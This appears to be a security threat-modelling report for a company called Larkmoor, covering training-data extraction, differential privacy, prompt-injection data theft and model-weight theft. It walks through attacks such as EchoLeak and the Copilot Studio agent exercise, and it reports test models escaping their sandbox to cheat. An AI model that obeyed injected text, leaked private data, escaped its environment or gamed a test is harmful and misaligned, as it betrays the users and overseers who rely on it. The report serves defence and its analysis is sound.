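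This standard is central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The study fine-tuned three leading models to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. It reports that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 answers per excerpt, and that the summaries may have revealed some of the wording. For a book of 300 excerpts, the models would write about a hundred times as much text as the book contains.

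Cooper's objection undermines the percentages but not the basic finding. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real, and that fine-tuning can expose memorised text. If Larkmoor lets customers fine-tune its model, it should test for extraction both before and after fine-tuning. Cooper also worked on both main book studies and on the LiRA experiments with language models, so results from other research groups would be valuable.

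### The consequences for privacy and copyright

Extraction is more likely to expose famous text than private text, because people have copied famous text many times. Private details can be repeated too, as when an email signature appears in thousands of archived messages. The 50-token standard could miss a phone number in such a signature. A shorter match can be convincing for random digits, since the chance of guessing ten of them is one in ten billion. An attacker who extracts a number will still struggle to tell whether it is real without another source to check it against.

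Copyright extraction matters to Larkmoor mainly as evidence in a lawsuit, because few people would pay $120 to extract a novel they could buy for much less. According to Ahmed and colleagues, US courts found in two rulings that training a language model can be fair use, within limits, but neither set of plaintiffs had shown that a model could output substantial parts of their books. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that memorised text inside the model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

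Cooper and colleagues noted in 2025 that US statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work and that a court might order the destruction of an infringing model. They also argued that memorisation varies too much between books for authors to sue easily as a group. Larkmoor should therefore test individual works, starting with popular or heavily repeated ones, because a model may have memorised a particular book even if its average memorisation is low. Larkmoor can do this with less computation than an outsider, since it has the training data and can calculate each passage's probability without generating thousands of answers.

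### Removing duplicates

Deduplication means deleting repeated text before training. Developers can easily remove exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each document and keeping one document per fingerprint. Near copies take more computation to find because, for example, two editions of a novel may differ throughout in spelling, punctuation and page headings. Developers also repeat some sources on purpose because they consider them especially useful, so strict deduplication would remove any benefit of that repetition.

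Even after careful deduplication removes every extra copy of a novel, its best-known passages may remain in reviews, essays and fan sites. Deduplication also doesn't guarantee protection for a passage that appears only once. Larkmoor should still deduplicate before considering more expensive protections, partly because those protections work less well on repeated records.

### Differential privacy and its cost

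Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *A* be the training method. *A* is differentially private if, for every set *Y* of possible trained models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *Y*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *Y*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. The other number, δ, allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026).

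The definition also limits membership inference. If *Y* contains every model on which the broker's test would flag a patient, the inequality becomes

true positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false positive rate + δ

If δ is small enough to ignore, these are the limits at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| ε | exp(ε) | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
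| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

With ε at 2, a broker who wrongly flagged 99 other people could expect to find at most about 7 of the 1,000 trial patients. An ε of 8 would not rule out a nearly perfect test, although real attacks may be far less accurate than the limit allows. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, for which exp(ε) is about 330 million.

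In DP-SGD, the usual method, the developer calculates the adjustment that each training example would make to the weights during training, cuts any large adjustment down to a fixed size, combines them, and adds random noise. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this often makes the model perform worse, because the noise can hide rare but useful facts along with private ones. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives an example from ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. The best ordinary models score around 90%, while a fully private one with ε at 8 scored 39.2%.

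Language models trained with differential privacy from the start are still small. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) has 1 billion parameters and was the largest such open-weight model at its release. Google reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and says the model is about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. No leading developer is publicly known to train its main commercial models with differential privacy.

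The unit of protection matters as much as ε. If the same letter appears in ten sequences, a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence can weaken to ε = 20 for the letter. Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from copying the model, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In tests, it has failed to hide facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

For Larkmoor's main model, differential privacy would probably reduce ability too much to be worthwhile. It is more practical for the hospital's fine-tuned model, which has a narrower task and more sensitive data. Larkmoor can check either model by adding invented records with random numbers, known as canaries, to the training data and later testing whether the model assigns those numbers a higher probability than other random numbers. The canaries have to be added before training, so Larkmoor should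 plan the test along with the dataset.

Larkmoor should also ask whether the trial letters need to be in the training data. Once a model has trained on a patient's letter, the only certain way to remove it is to retrain from a point before the model saw it. Faster methods give weaker assurance. If the model only has to look up letters, Larkmoor can keep them in a database and control who may open each one.

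## Finding what a deployed application can be made to disclose

If Larkmoor keeps the trial letters in a database instead of the training set, the model's weights contain nothing from them. But to answer a question about one of those patients, an application has to fetch her letter and add it to the model's prompt. The model can then repeat the letter word for word, so an attacker may need only one successful request.

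### Training data and context

A model's context is the text it processes while it runs. Data in the context is easier to steal than training data but easier to protect, because ordinary software decides what goes in before the model runs, and no prompt can extract a document that the software never fetched.

Sensitive context comes from four main places. The system prompt is part of every conversation. Retrieved documents depend on the question, and MITRE notes that a retrieval database can include most of an organisation's internal documents, sometimes with passwords left in them. Other users' records get in when people share a conversation, when an agent keeps notes between conversations, or when it can open records that its user can't. An agent can also fetch files and messages through its tools. These enter the context only when the agent fetches them, so an inventory should list everything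 the agent could open, not just what it normally opens.

### Tracing the data flows

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, blames this kind of theft on a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send information out. An application with only two of the three may still misbehave, but an outsider can't use it to steal private data in this way. A team can find where the three meet as follows:

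1. List everything that can enter the context, including what tools and saved notes can add.
2. Mark an input as private if anyone who might receive the output should not see it.
3. Mark an input as untrusted if an outsider can write any part of it. A customer's file can be both private and untrusted if the customer filled in some of the fields.
4. List everything that can leave, including replies, emails, saved files, web requests, links and images.
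5. Look for conversations where all three marks occur, and follow saved notes into later conversations.

Teams often overlook images as a way for an application to leak data. To display a picture from the web, a program sends the picture's address to the server that hosts it. If a model has written private text into that address, the server's owner receives the text.

Larkmoor's team traces its support agent and finds more than the ticket attack it already knew about.

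| Flow | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Slightly sensitive | No | No |
| New ticket | Only the sender's own | Yes | No |
| Customer files | Yes, for any customer | Yes, in some fields | No |
| Similar past tickets | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent's saved notes | Yes | Yes, if they quote tickets | Into later conversations |
| Reply to the customer | Whatever the agent includes | No | Yes |
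| Staff dashboard that displays replies | Whatever the agent includes | No | Yes, because it loads images |

Past tickets are an unexpected risk, because an attacker could write one that the agent retrieves weeks later while helping another customer. The reply would go to that customer, but the dashboard might load an image in it and so send the customer's details to the attacker. Saved notes create the same risk, which could remain after Larkmoor has deleted the original ticket.

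### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The email contained instructions worded as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

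The attack was zero-click, meaning it worked without the employee clicking anything. It exposed whatever was in Copilot's context, which could include any email or file the employee was allowed to read. It got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for images. The list failed because one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites.

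Aim reported the flaw that January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, and neither company knew of any real attack. Aim wrote on the site of Cato Networks (2025) that, as far as it knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

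EchoLeak does not seem to be the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, although Reddy and Gujral call it that. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar leak from the same assistant, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. EchoLeak's advance was that it did not need the user to click a link, as the earlier attack did.

Researchers have kept finding new routes:

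- In June 2026 Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, reported that a single click could expose login codes, emails, meeting details and files in Copilot.
- In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, which leaked data with the help of false entries in Copilot's memory.
- On 3 December Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that they sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November.

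Mascellino (2026) reports a similar flaw in Atlassian's Rovo assistant in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. The flaw, since fixed, let an attacker extract company data with one crafted link. Many of the companies that find these flaws sell AI security products, so they have a reason to make them sound alarming, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. A threat model should therefore assume that a patched assistant still has undiscovered flaws that let attackers extract data.

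### An exercise on a customer-service agent

In 2025 researchers at the security company Zenity attacked a customer-service agent on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. According to PromptRiskDB, they used injected instructions to find out the agent's knowledge sources and tools. They then got it to collect private customer data from a document database and a customer management system and send the data out with its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the flaw quickly, and the original prompts no longer work, though others might.

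Larkmoor's agent resembles this one more than it resembles Copilot, because outsiders write to it directly. The data also left through a tool that the agent needed for its job, so blocking images would not have stopped the leak.

### One incident under four tactics

ATLAS splits an incident like these into several techniques. Zenity worked with MITRE on some of the entries for agents.

| What happens | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Where a control could go |
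|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions in an email or ticket | LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | Between outside text and private data |
| The instructions stay in the agent's memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence | On what the agent may save |
| The agent fetches private records | Data from AI Services | Collection | On the agent's permissions |
| The agent sends the records with a tool | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | On recipients and contents |
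| The user's software loads an image whose address contains the records | LLM Response Rendering | Exfiltration | On what the software may load |

The split helps because a team that can't prevent the injection can still block a later step. It also shows when a company has put all its controls at one step. Three different injection filters, for example, would all belong to the first row, and an attacker who got past them would face no further controls.

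The label "Execution" can mislead here, because EchoLeak, like the ticket attack, ran none of the attacker's code. Security software that looks for malicious programs may find only an approved assistant using approved tools. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes such an attack, which triggers no alerts and breaks no policy. Network monitoring can also miss these attacks. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the stolen data was sent from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have had no record of the transfer.

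According to PromptRiskDB, in an exercise dated 3 February 2026, HiddenLayer researchers used a web page to make the OpenClaw agent run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. Larkmoor's incident records should therefore include whether any code ran and whether any planted instructions remain, because someone would have to search the agent's notes and documents for those instructions.

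Splitting an incident can also hide how serious it is. Reading customer files and sending email are normal features of a support agent, so a reviewer who rated them separately might rate both low-risk. Reddy and Gujral matched EchoLeak's steps to at least five entries in OWASP's 2023 list. Larkmoor should give the whole chain one rating, based on the data that leaves at the end.

### How often injection succeeds

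*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition to attack 13 leading models of late 2025. In its 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and tried to trigger a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what it had done. Of about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

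Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which is 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some targets may resist everything they try. Still, the number of successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. Limiting tickets would help Larkmoor less than these figures suggest, because an attacker can rehearse on the public API, which uses the same model.

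Those models are now a year old. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026 that included theft of private data. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4. On average, 19.6% of its attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. These rates are much higher than the competition's, but the tasks, attacks and models all differ, so the gap does not show that agents have become easier to attack.

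Both figures are averages that include many attacks that fail. ShadowLeak reported that its finished attack worked every time in repeated tests. That success rate is more relevant once an attacker has found something that works on Larkmoor's agent. Larkmoor should run its own test and report how many attempts the testers needed before their first success.

### What the controls cost

The best control depends on whether the attacker is the agent's user. In the ticket attack, the attacker is the user and wants someone else's file. In EchoLeak, the attacker was an outsider who had sent an email, and the user was the victim.

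| Control | Would it stop EchoLeak? | Would it stop the ticket attack? | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only its user's permissions | No | Yes | Help with anyone else's records |
| Keep outside text and private data in separate contexts | Yes | Yes | Answers that need both |
| Block outside links and images | Yes | No, because the reply contains the data | Clickable sources and pictures |
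| Have a person approve each reply or action | No, because the image loads without an action to approve | Usually, if the approver is careful | Speed |

Permissions are the most dependable of these for Larkmoor, because ordinary software enforces them and the model can't override them. They did not protect Copilot's users, because Copilot read only what the employee could already read.

Separating outside text from private data is difficult. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text and telling the model not to obey it, but this relies on the model to follow one instruction and ignore another. Keeping outside text and private data fully apart would stop an assistant from comparing a supplier's email with the company's contract. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted text enters its context. Every support ticket is untrusted, so applying this rule strictly would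 leave Larkmoor's agent with no tools.

Outbound restrictions need testing. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. This measure is simple and hard to get round. Lists of approved destinations keep more features but can fail, as EchoLeak showed. One of the ReLeak attacks got data out of a sandbox (an isolated area for running code) that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outbound traffic. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo leaked data despite company-wide restrictions on web search. Larkmoor's testers should try to send harmless data through every route documented as closed.

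Human approval costs the most staff time. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 tickets a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each reply:

5,000 × 30 seconds = about 42 hours of work a day

People who approve thousands of replies also stop reading them carefully. ATLAS has an entry for attackers who flood reviewers with minor actions to waste their time. MITRE therefore suggests matching the level of approval to the consequences of the action, so Larkmoor could require approval only when the agent sends a file or changes an account.

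Without controls, injected instructions can also make an application less useful. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini's usefulness score, as judged by a language model, fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when the tasks contained injected instructions.

Larkmoor decides to start with permissions. Its software will identify the customer from the login, never from the ticket's text, and will let the agent open only that customer's file. If 3% of tickets concern another person's account, such as a manager asking about a colleague's, the agent will pass 150 a day to staff. At four minutes each, these will take ten hours a day, about a quarter of the time needed to check every reply. Larkmoor will also replace the past tickets with help articles written by staff, though the agent will lose some useful examples of how staff solved unusual problems. Finally, it will keep each customer's notes separate and turn off images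 in the dashboard.

### When a system prompt is a secret

Whether a system prompt needs protecting depends on what someone could do with it. Most of the support agent's prompt covers tone, opening hours and which topics to avoid, and Larkmoor would lose nothing by publishing those parts. A prompt that took months to perfect is worth more, and MITRE notes that system prompts can be part of a provider's competitive advantage. Telling the model not to reveal such a prompt is reasonable, but a determined user may well get it anyway, because the text is in every conversation.

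Some prompts contain rules that only work while they are secret. If the prompt lets the agent refund up to $200 without approval, anyone who reads it knows to claim $199. The billing software should check each claim instead, so that the rule still works after it leaks. Names of customers and unreleased products are better left out of the prompt.

A prompt should never contain passwords or API keys. Anyone who extracts a key can use it outside the agent, without the agent's limits, until someone revokes it. Every log that stores the prompt also stores the key. The key doesn't have to be in the prompt, because the software that runs a tool can add it after the model calls the tool. MITRE reports that developers often leave keys in agents' configuration files for convenience, although safer storage exists.

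Moving the key out of the prompt does not stop an injected instruction from using the tool, so the key should permit only what the agent needs. Larkmoor should also search its prompts, configuration files and retrieval database for old keys and cancel any it finds, because deleting the text does not disable copies that someone has already taken.

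## Estimating the risk that weights are stolen from internal systems

Larkmoor cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights as it can a key that leaks from a prompt. The thief gets the exact model, rather than an imitation or a small part of the parameters, and can run it in private without Larkmoor's safeguards. The thief does not get Larkmoor's later versions, its training set or the staff who could build a successor.

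Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens for $78 million. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but many more employees know it than can read the weights, and the structure of the weight files may reveal it.

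### Following the weights

Larkmoor's access inventory lists who can reach the model, but the weights also move between systems, and a thief could steal whichever copy is least protected.

| Stage | What it holds | Likely routes for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Weights that change as training proceeds | Malicious software packages, training staff |
| Checkpoint storage | Copies saved during training | Forgotten copies, stolen credentials |
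| Registry | Every finished version | Intrusion through an automated account, registry readers |
| Inference servers | Weights in memory, ready to use | Software flaws, serving engineers, hardware side channels |
| Partner cloud | Another full copy | The partner's administrators, physical access |
| Staff machines | Credentials, and sometimes stray copies | Phishing, stolen laptops, bribery |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the training software saves so it can resume after a failure. The last few checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. RAND warns that security teams may not know about leftover checkpoints or about copies that researchers meant to keep only briefly. Larkmoor's list of official copies won't include these, so it should also search its storage for files of about the right size.

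Attackers can get into the training cluster through suppliers. In December 2022, someone added a malicious package to a test version of PyTorch, the software that many developers use to train models. The package collected sensitive data from machines that installed it.

An intruder at a registry may be an AI model rather than a person. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

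A hardware side channel leaks information through a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use, radio emissions or timing. RAND reports that many experts think weights are too large, and side channels too slow, for a thief to copy a whole model this way. But a 256-bit encryption key is 12.5 billion times smaller than Larkmoor's weights. Someone who obtained the key through a side channel would still have to copy the encrypted files, so Larkmoor should store the key and the files separately and watch for theft of either.

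Shared machines create a similar problem. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory. Larkmoor should therefore ask its cloud partner whether other customers' programs ever run on the same processors as its own.

### RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real systems of some kind.

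| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner has not yet patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an engineer into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in the login system |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting a model to run harmful code |
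| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a machine with no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee |

The AI-specific category includes model extraction and distillation, which don't require a break-in. Some of the other methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Disconnecting a system from the internet is also not fully reliable. One expert said that classified networks that are supposed to be isolated made about 300 unintended connections a year.

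An adversary can hide their identity when approaching an employee. For example, a foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness when talking to someone who thinks Larkmoor is too secretive, or as an opponent of rapid AI progress to someone who fears it. Larkmoor therefore cannot rely on its staff's loyalty, because some might help an attacker for reasons they consider honourable.

The experts rated each route from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each of five levels of attacker. Larkmoor cannot copy these ratings into its threat model as probabilities. They assume an average technology company with basic security and describe a single operation, so repeated attempts would raise the risk. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about side channels, physical break-ins and other methods that mainly states use.

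### Five levels of attacker and five levels of security

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the attacker definitions, which include the following scales of effort.

| Attacker | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level | Measures added at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
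| Amateur | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Access controls, encrypted weights, multi-factor login |
| Professional opportunist | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside reviews |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | SL3 | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
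| Leading cyber institution, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| Leading cyber institution, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Complete network isolation except for production use, protection against advanced side channels |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attackers, two layers would let through 1% and four would let through 0.01%. But real layers often share a weakness, such as one administrator who controls them all, and none of them protects a copy stored elsewhere.

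A state that has paid $500,000 to develop a way into a common browser can use it against many targets, so attacking Larkmoor as well may cost it very little. The budgets are therefore easy to misread as the price of attacking one target. A company may be badly wrong if it considers itself safe because an attack would cost more than its model is worth.

Larkmoor's second goal statement names a state-backed group, which calls for at least SL4. Larkmoor keeps its official copies on servers, as SL2 requires, but it cannot explain 12 of the automated accounts that read the registry. RAND advises organisations to get the controls at one level working well before investing in the next. It makes an exception for those that must move up several levels quickly, because some advanced measures take years to build.

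### How long 400 GB takes to leave

A thief on the network has to move the weights out before anyone notices. Larkmoor's 400 GB of weights is 3.2 trillion bits, and the transfer time is that number divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| Speed of connection | Time to transfer 400 GB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 53 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 8.9 hours |
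| 1 megabit a second | 37 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, the thief could finish before an engineer had read the first alert. At 1 megabit a second, Larkmoor would have more than a month to find the intrusion. An egress limit gives defenders this extra time by capping how much data can leave a protected system in a given period. It also limits the theft however the attacker got in, because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its network.

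A strict limit is practical for Larkmoor because text takes up so little space. If each of its million accounts received 5,000 words a day, at about 6 bytes a word, the total would be

1,000,000 × 5,000 × 6 bytes = 30 GB a day

or an average of 2.8 megabits a second. Larkmoor would need a higher cap at busy times, but nothing close to 10 gigabits a second. Even if a thief took over all 30 GB and every customer lost service, copying the weights would take 13 days.

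*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* adds that text usually compresses better than weights do, so a company that compresses its answers could tighten the limit and slow a thief more than its customers. The paper also sketches a more extreme design in which the most capable model can answer questions only in a limited number of bits, and a weaker model turns those answers into full text.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits, which control the data leaving the environments that hold its weights, as part of its ASL-3 protections. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would still struggle to copy a model before being caught. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for Claude.

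The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right for different products. Larkmoor's text service needs little capacity, but a company that generates video would need far more, and a thief could use that capacity to steal the weights.

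### What weakens an egress limit

Compression is the most obvious problem. Ordinary compression methods have to keep a model fast to run, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair, its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The repair used about a billion tokens, compared with the 7 trillion Alibaba used to train the model.

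Brown and colleagues conclude that thieves could shrink models by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting some thefts from months to days. That range should be treated with caution, partly because a larger model, Qwen2-7B, scored 48.5% on MMLU after compression to 1.52 bits per parameter, compared with about 70% reported by Alibaba for the original, though it had much less repair training. The case for compression to 0.1 bits rests mainly on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, not on a test of the model's abilities. The ratios also assume a starting point of 16 bits per parameter. Larkmoor already stores its weights at 8 bits, so compressing them to the same final size would halve the ratio.

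The next table assumes a 1-megabit limit and a 5% chance each day that Larkmoor detects the theft. As in Brown and colleagues' model, the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Transfer time | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as stored | 400 GB | 37 days | 15% |
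| 1.15, tested on a small model | 57.5 GB | 5.3 days | 76% |
| 0.1, speculative | 5 GB | 11 hours | 98% |

An egress limit is therefore only as effective as the detection that accompanies it. If Larkmoor raised its chance of detecting a theft to 30% per day, the thief in the middle row would finish undetected only about 15% of the time.

Brown and colleagues also consider a defender who inspects all outgoing traffic, so that the thief has to hide the weights inside answers to accounts under their control. The time in days is then

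*T* = *M* / (*c* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the model's size, *c* is how many times smaller compression makes it, *E* is the data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of that data that can carry stolen material. Suppose a thief has 24,000 accounts at Larkmoor, as many as in the campaigns Anthropic reported, and can use 10% of what each receives.

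| Size after compression | Text only, 30 KB per account per day | Text and a 1 MB image per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB | 15 years | 162 days |
| 57.5 GB | 2.2 years | 23 days |
| 5 GB | 69 days | 2 days |

One image a day makes the theft about 34 times as fast. If Larkmoor decides to sell image generation, its security team should repeat this calculation before the launch, because the new product would weaken an existing control without anyone changing it.

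A limit on each connection is weaker when an attacker can use several at once. Ten connections that each allow 1 megabit a second could together carry 400 GB in 3.7 days. Larkmoor should therefore set one combined limit across every route out, including backups, monitoring tools and the cloud partner's own connection. A limit set in software may also fail if an intruder gains administrator privileges and raises it, so RAND includes limits built into hardware at SL4.

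Larkmoor itself sometimes has to move the whole model, for instance to give the partner a new version. A thief could exploit an exception to the egress limit for that transfer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of 43 controls based on a US government catalogue, avoids this problem. Its outline of *security architecture* puts physical bandwidth limits around the systems that hold weights and requires encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed those limits. The media then need guarding, because bandwidth limits don't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

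Brown and colleagues also tested defences built into the model and favoured forensic watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights that they found cheap and reasonably robust. If Larkmoor marked the partner's copy differently from its own, it could tell which one had leaked, though only after the theft.

### Fewer people, two approvals and protected memory

Larkmoor's inventory lists 67 people who can read the registry or who control the serving machines or the training pipeline. If each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else do so, the chance of at least one theft would be

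1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁷ = 6.5% a year

With 20 people, the risk would be 2%. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of people. The experts consulted by RAND disagreed sharply about how far to reduce that number. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

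A better interface can settle part of that dispute. Most engineers need to run, test or further train the model, but few need to copy the weight files. Larkmoor could let them send jobs to a service that reads the weights and returns only results, so that they could keep working while fewer of them could copy the weights.

Two-person approval means nobody can read or move the weights without a colleague's agreement. It stops a lone insider or an intruder with one stolen account. Anthropic included such a rule in its ASL-3 protections. The approval works only if the second person understands the request and no single administrator can give both approvals. It should also cover changes to any program that can read the weights. Otherwise, an engineer who is refused access could copy the weights by altering a program that one of the 40 automated accounts runs.

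Encryption protects files in storage, but the serving machines have to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the data in a protected area that the machine's other software and administrators can't read, and it proves which program is running before the owner releases the key. Larkmoor could use this to keep the weights from the cloud partner's administrators. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly called it the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing does not help if the approved program has a flaw that lets the weights out, and some side channels may still reveal what happens inside the protected area.

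### Known leaks and thefts

Few public cases involve the weights of a leading model, and none of those below began with a break-in at the developer.

| Case | What got out | How | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | A complete model | Someone posted it online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | A version of an older model | An employee of an early customer leaked it, according to Mistral's chief executive | Yes |
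| Microsoft, 2023 | 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords and keys | An access link gave wider permissions than Microsoft intended | None reported |
| Google, 2022–23 | Trade secrets about AI chips and computing systems | An engineer copied the files | No |

RAND counts the first case, and arguably the second, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases, the developer had already allowed the weights to leave its own systems. Larkmoor should therefore treat each organisation that receives a copy as a possible source of a leak, regardless of its contract terms.

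The Google engineer was Linwei Ding, whom US prosecutors charged in 2024. Ding had taken more than a thousand confidential files while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case is good evidence that insiders steal from AI companies, but little evidence of how hard it would be to take weights, because documents about chips are much smaller than a large model and many more employees need to read them.

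The lack of known break-ins is only slightly reassuring. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the great majority of major state operations never become public. A thief who uses a stolen model only in private may also leave no trace.

### Stealing datasets and research ideas

An intruder who reaches Larkmoor's storage may prefer the training data to the weights. If the dataset is 10 terabytes, copying it would take about two hours at 10 gigabits a second and two and a half years at 1 megabit a second. But the letters about 1,000 trial patients might total only 2 megabytes, which could be copied in 16 seconds even at the slower rate. An egress limit can therefore protect the dataset as a whole but give almost no protection to its most sensitive part. Larkmoor needs to separate those records,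 encrypt them and limit who can open them.

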